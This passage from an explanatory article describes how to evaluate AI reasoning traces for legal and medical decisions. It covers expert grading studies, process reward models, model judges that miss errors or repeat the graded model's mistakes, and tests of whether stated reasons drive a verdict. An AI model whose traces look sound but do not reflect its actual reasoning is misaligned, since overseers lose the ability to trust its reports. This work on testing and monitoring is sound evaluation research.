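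Premises and inferences need separate scores because errors in them have different remedies. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) analysed experts' comments on models' essays. When the prompt included the relevant statutes, the share of commented essays with missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34% to 17%. The share with weak application of the law to the facts hardly changed (31% and 28%). These figures rest on only 32 and 36 essays, but the pattern is plausible, because giving a model the text of the benefit rule can stop it from misquoting the rule but doesn't show it how to apply the rule to someone who spent five months abroad.

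Reviewers need a written marking standard too, because experts disagree about reasoning. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one Thai examiner faulted an essay for omitting "the decisive provision", while another thought the provision was implicit. In *ClinicRealm* (2026), five clinicians graded models' reasoning, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

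### How often are right answers wrong underneath?

Several studies in medicine and law have graded the route to an answer as well as the answer itself:

- *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) compared four models with human experts. Each model answered 110 questions about flaws in published medical studies and gave its reasons.
- *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (2024) examined an early image-reading model's explanations on a medical picture quiz.
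- Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, gave 12 models 531 short questions about German law. A model graded these answers, not a lawyer.
- Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 96 hospital admissions stage by stage to seven AI systems, which had to choose tests and treatments using only the evidence available at each stage. Clinicians scored a sample of these decisions, and the researchers used the scores to calibrate a model judge.
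- Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked the steps of a small model on medical exam questions before and after they trained it on a stronger model's traces.

| Study | Fault behind a right answer | How common |
|---|---|---|
| *Risk of Bias Assessment* | Wrong reasoning | 4% of right answers |
| Nagl and colleagues | Weak application of the law to the facts | 4% of right decisions |
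| *Hidden Flaws* | A flaw anywhere in the explanation | 36% of right answers |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | At least one clinically unacceptable decision on the way | 25% of runs with an acceptable diagnosis |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | At least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm | 55% of runs with an acceptable diagnosis |
| Jiang and colleagues | A factual error in a step | 22% of steps before training, 38% after |

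The rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. A hospital stay contains several decisions, so the chance that at least one is bad is much higher than for any single decision. Both 4% rates follow from the figures in those studies.

The most useful warning comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that training raised the model's majority-vote accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1% while its steps got worse. Two clinical experts confirmed the decline by labelling 450 steps without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found that error rates rose from about 23% to 36%. An office that checked only the answers or only the steps would have missed one of these changes.

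### Models that grade steps

Experts can't read every trace, so developers train models to do it. A *process reward model* gives each step a score. In the original approach, people label the steps in many solutions as right or wrong, and the model learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far. If the label y is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, and the model's score is s, training minimises

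−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

which penalises confident mistakes most. According to *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), training on such labels worked better for mathematics than training on final outcomes alone. Developers use the scores to train other models and to filter solutions.

Human labels are expensive, but cheaper training signals have drawbacks. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows that a scorer trained indirectly from final outcomes can keep giving high scores after a fatal error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer without human labels, using a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, this scorer got 58.3 out of 100 on grade-school problems and 39.8 on the hardest set. The same base model, prompted to act as a judge, got 49.8 and 26.6. Both did worst on the hard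 problems, where a reader would most need help.

Model judges do better when they have a reference answer. Han and colleagues' judge agreed closely with human graders on exam answers (r = 0.91) but only weakly with two lawyers on the real cases (r = 0.31). The 0.31 figure is uncertain because the lawyers graded only 10 of the real-case tasks and disagreed with each other. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (2025), a judge had a precision of 0.85, so experts rejected about 15% of the reasoning it accepted. In one case, it gave credit for a tentative idea that was dropped later in the trace.

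Giving a model judge the correct answer doesn't always help it catch errors. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) gave four small or older models 142 medical outputs that physicians had failed, along with the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of these outputs, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that had written some of the outputs in the study, passed every one it validly scored. Nagl and colleagues tested whether six newer model judges could replace a human grader. Two qualified on solutions written by people, but none did on solutions written by models. However, the test included only 15 model-written solutions, so a good judge could easily have failed it.

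The most serious problem is that a judge may make the same errors as the model it grades. Suppose a system decides 4% of cases wrongly, and a judge misses 20% of those errors at random. Then only 0.8% of cases contain an undetected error. But if all the errors come from misreading the income limit, and the judge misreads it too, nearly all of that 4% goes undetected. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of a related circularity when developers use the same family of judges to train and evaluate a model.

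The office can test the judge by planting known errors in traces, including a missing income limit, and counting how many the judge flags. Even a mediocre judge can then help the office decide which traces a person should read first.

### Do the decisive steps matter?

For the last test, the office edits a decisive step and has the model continue from there, as Lanham and colleagues did. If the verdict depends on that step, replacing "18,500 is below 20,000" with "21,500 is above 20,000" should change the verdict to "not due". The office should also rerun unedited traces for comparison.

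In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the factors behind each answer. They then removed each factor from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the factors, and less often on questions where the model's answers were steady. They conclude that a steady answer may rest on a stable shortcut.

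But as with Basu and Chakraborty's step removals, a low rate may only mean that the remaining clues were enough. Chance could also explain part of the link with steadiness. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, 4% to 27% of the answers differed from the model's usual one, depending on the model. Unsteady answers will therefore seem to depend on more factors. In the researchers' worked example, one "causal" factor was DiGeorge syndrome, the model's own diagnosis. That diagnosis doesn't appear in the printed case, so removing it should have changed nothing.

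### Is it enough to validate the decisions?

An office could leave the traces out of its case for relying on the system, because the bound of 3/n holds whether the traces are good, bad or hidden. Also, faithfulness scores depend heavily on the method, experts disagree about reasoning, and a provider may show only a summary of the trace. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* concludes from tests of three closed models that visible traces add no evidence of faithful reasoning beyond what tests of the answers capture. However, its main trace-editing measure couldn't be run on those models.

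Traces can reveal errors the sample missed, which is the argument for keeping them. Suppose all the applicants over 65 in the office's 300 files happened to have low incomes. The system gets every case right, but one trace contains the sentence "Every resident over 65 gets the benefit". A caseworker who reads it can write a new test case about a 67-year-old who earns 45,000. If the system grants the benefit, the office has found an error. If it doesn't, the sentence was harmless in that case. *TRUST* (2026) gives a similar invented example in which two models reach the same correct stroke-risk score, but one does so only because its mistakes cancel out.

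These arguments are compatible. The office has reason to investigate a bad step, but it shouldn't count a good trace as evidence that the verdict is right. It can base its claim about accuracy on tested decisions and use the traces to find new tests. If it sends applicants the written reasons, it has to check those for accuracy too, because they become part of its output. In medicine, each intermediate choice needs testing, because a choice such as withholding a drug can harm a patient directly.

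### When to abstain, refer or retest

A system should abstain when the file lacks a fact that the rule requires, so that the office can ask the applicant for it. It should refer a case to a person when the facts are there but applying the rule takes judgement, as with long stays abroad. It also has good reason to refer a case when its runs disagree, a step fails a check, or the test sample included no cases of that type.

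For less clear cases, the decision depends on costs. If q is the chance that the system's verdict is wrong, L the cost of that error and R the cost of a review, and the reviewer is nearly always right, a referral is worthwhile when

qL > R.

If a wrong refusal costs 50 times as much as a review, the system should refer any refusal with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If a wrong payment costs 10 times as much as a review, the threshold for payments is 10%. The office should estimate the chance of error from its test cases, not from the model's stated confidence. Suppose five runs agreed on 280 of the 300 test files, with no errors, and disagreed on the other 20, where the majority verdict was wrong 6 times. The error rate is about 30% when the runs disagree, so the system should refer such cases. When they agree, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.1%, which is below both thresholds.

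Only the cases that the system decides count towards its error bound. The office should also report how many cases it refers, because a system that refers every case would make no errors but save no work.

A referral also needs a careful handover. Chen, Jiang and colleagues stopped AI systems at their first error and compared two kinds of feedback. Simply telling the system to reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while a correction with clinical reasons fixed 73.6%. But the systems introduced new, potentially unsafe elements after 30.2% of the detailed corrections and 19.7% of the simple instructions to reconsider. A caseworker who corrects the system's reading of Ruth's income should therefore check the new verdict too, or decide the case herself. Human review can also fail. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite a hospital deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended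 up in the final clinical records.

The office should retest whenever the model, the prompt, the rule or the mix of applicants changes. It should also test a fresh random sample at regular intervals, because a provider can alter a model without changing its name. The old cases are useful for a quick check, but a new bound requires cases that nobody has used to adjust the system. The office should repeat every test because an update can improve the verdicts while making the written reasons worse, as happened with Jiang and colleagues' model.
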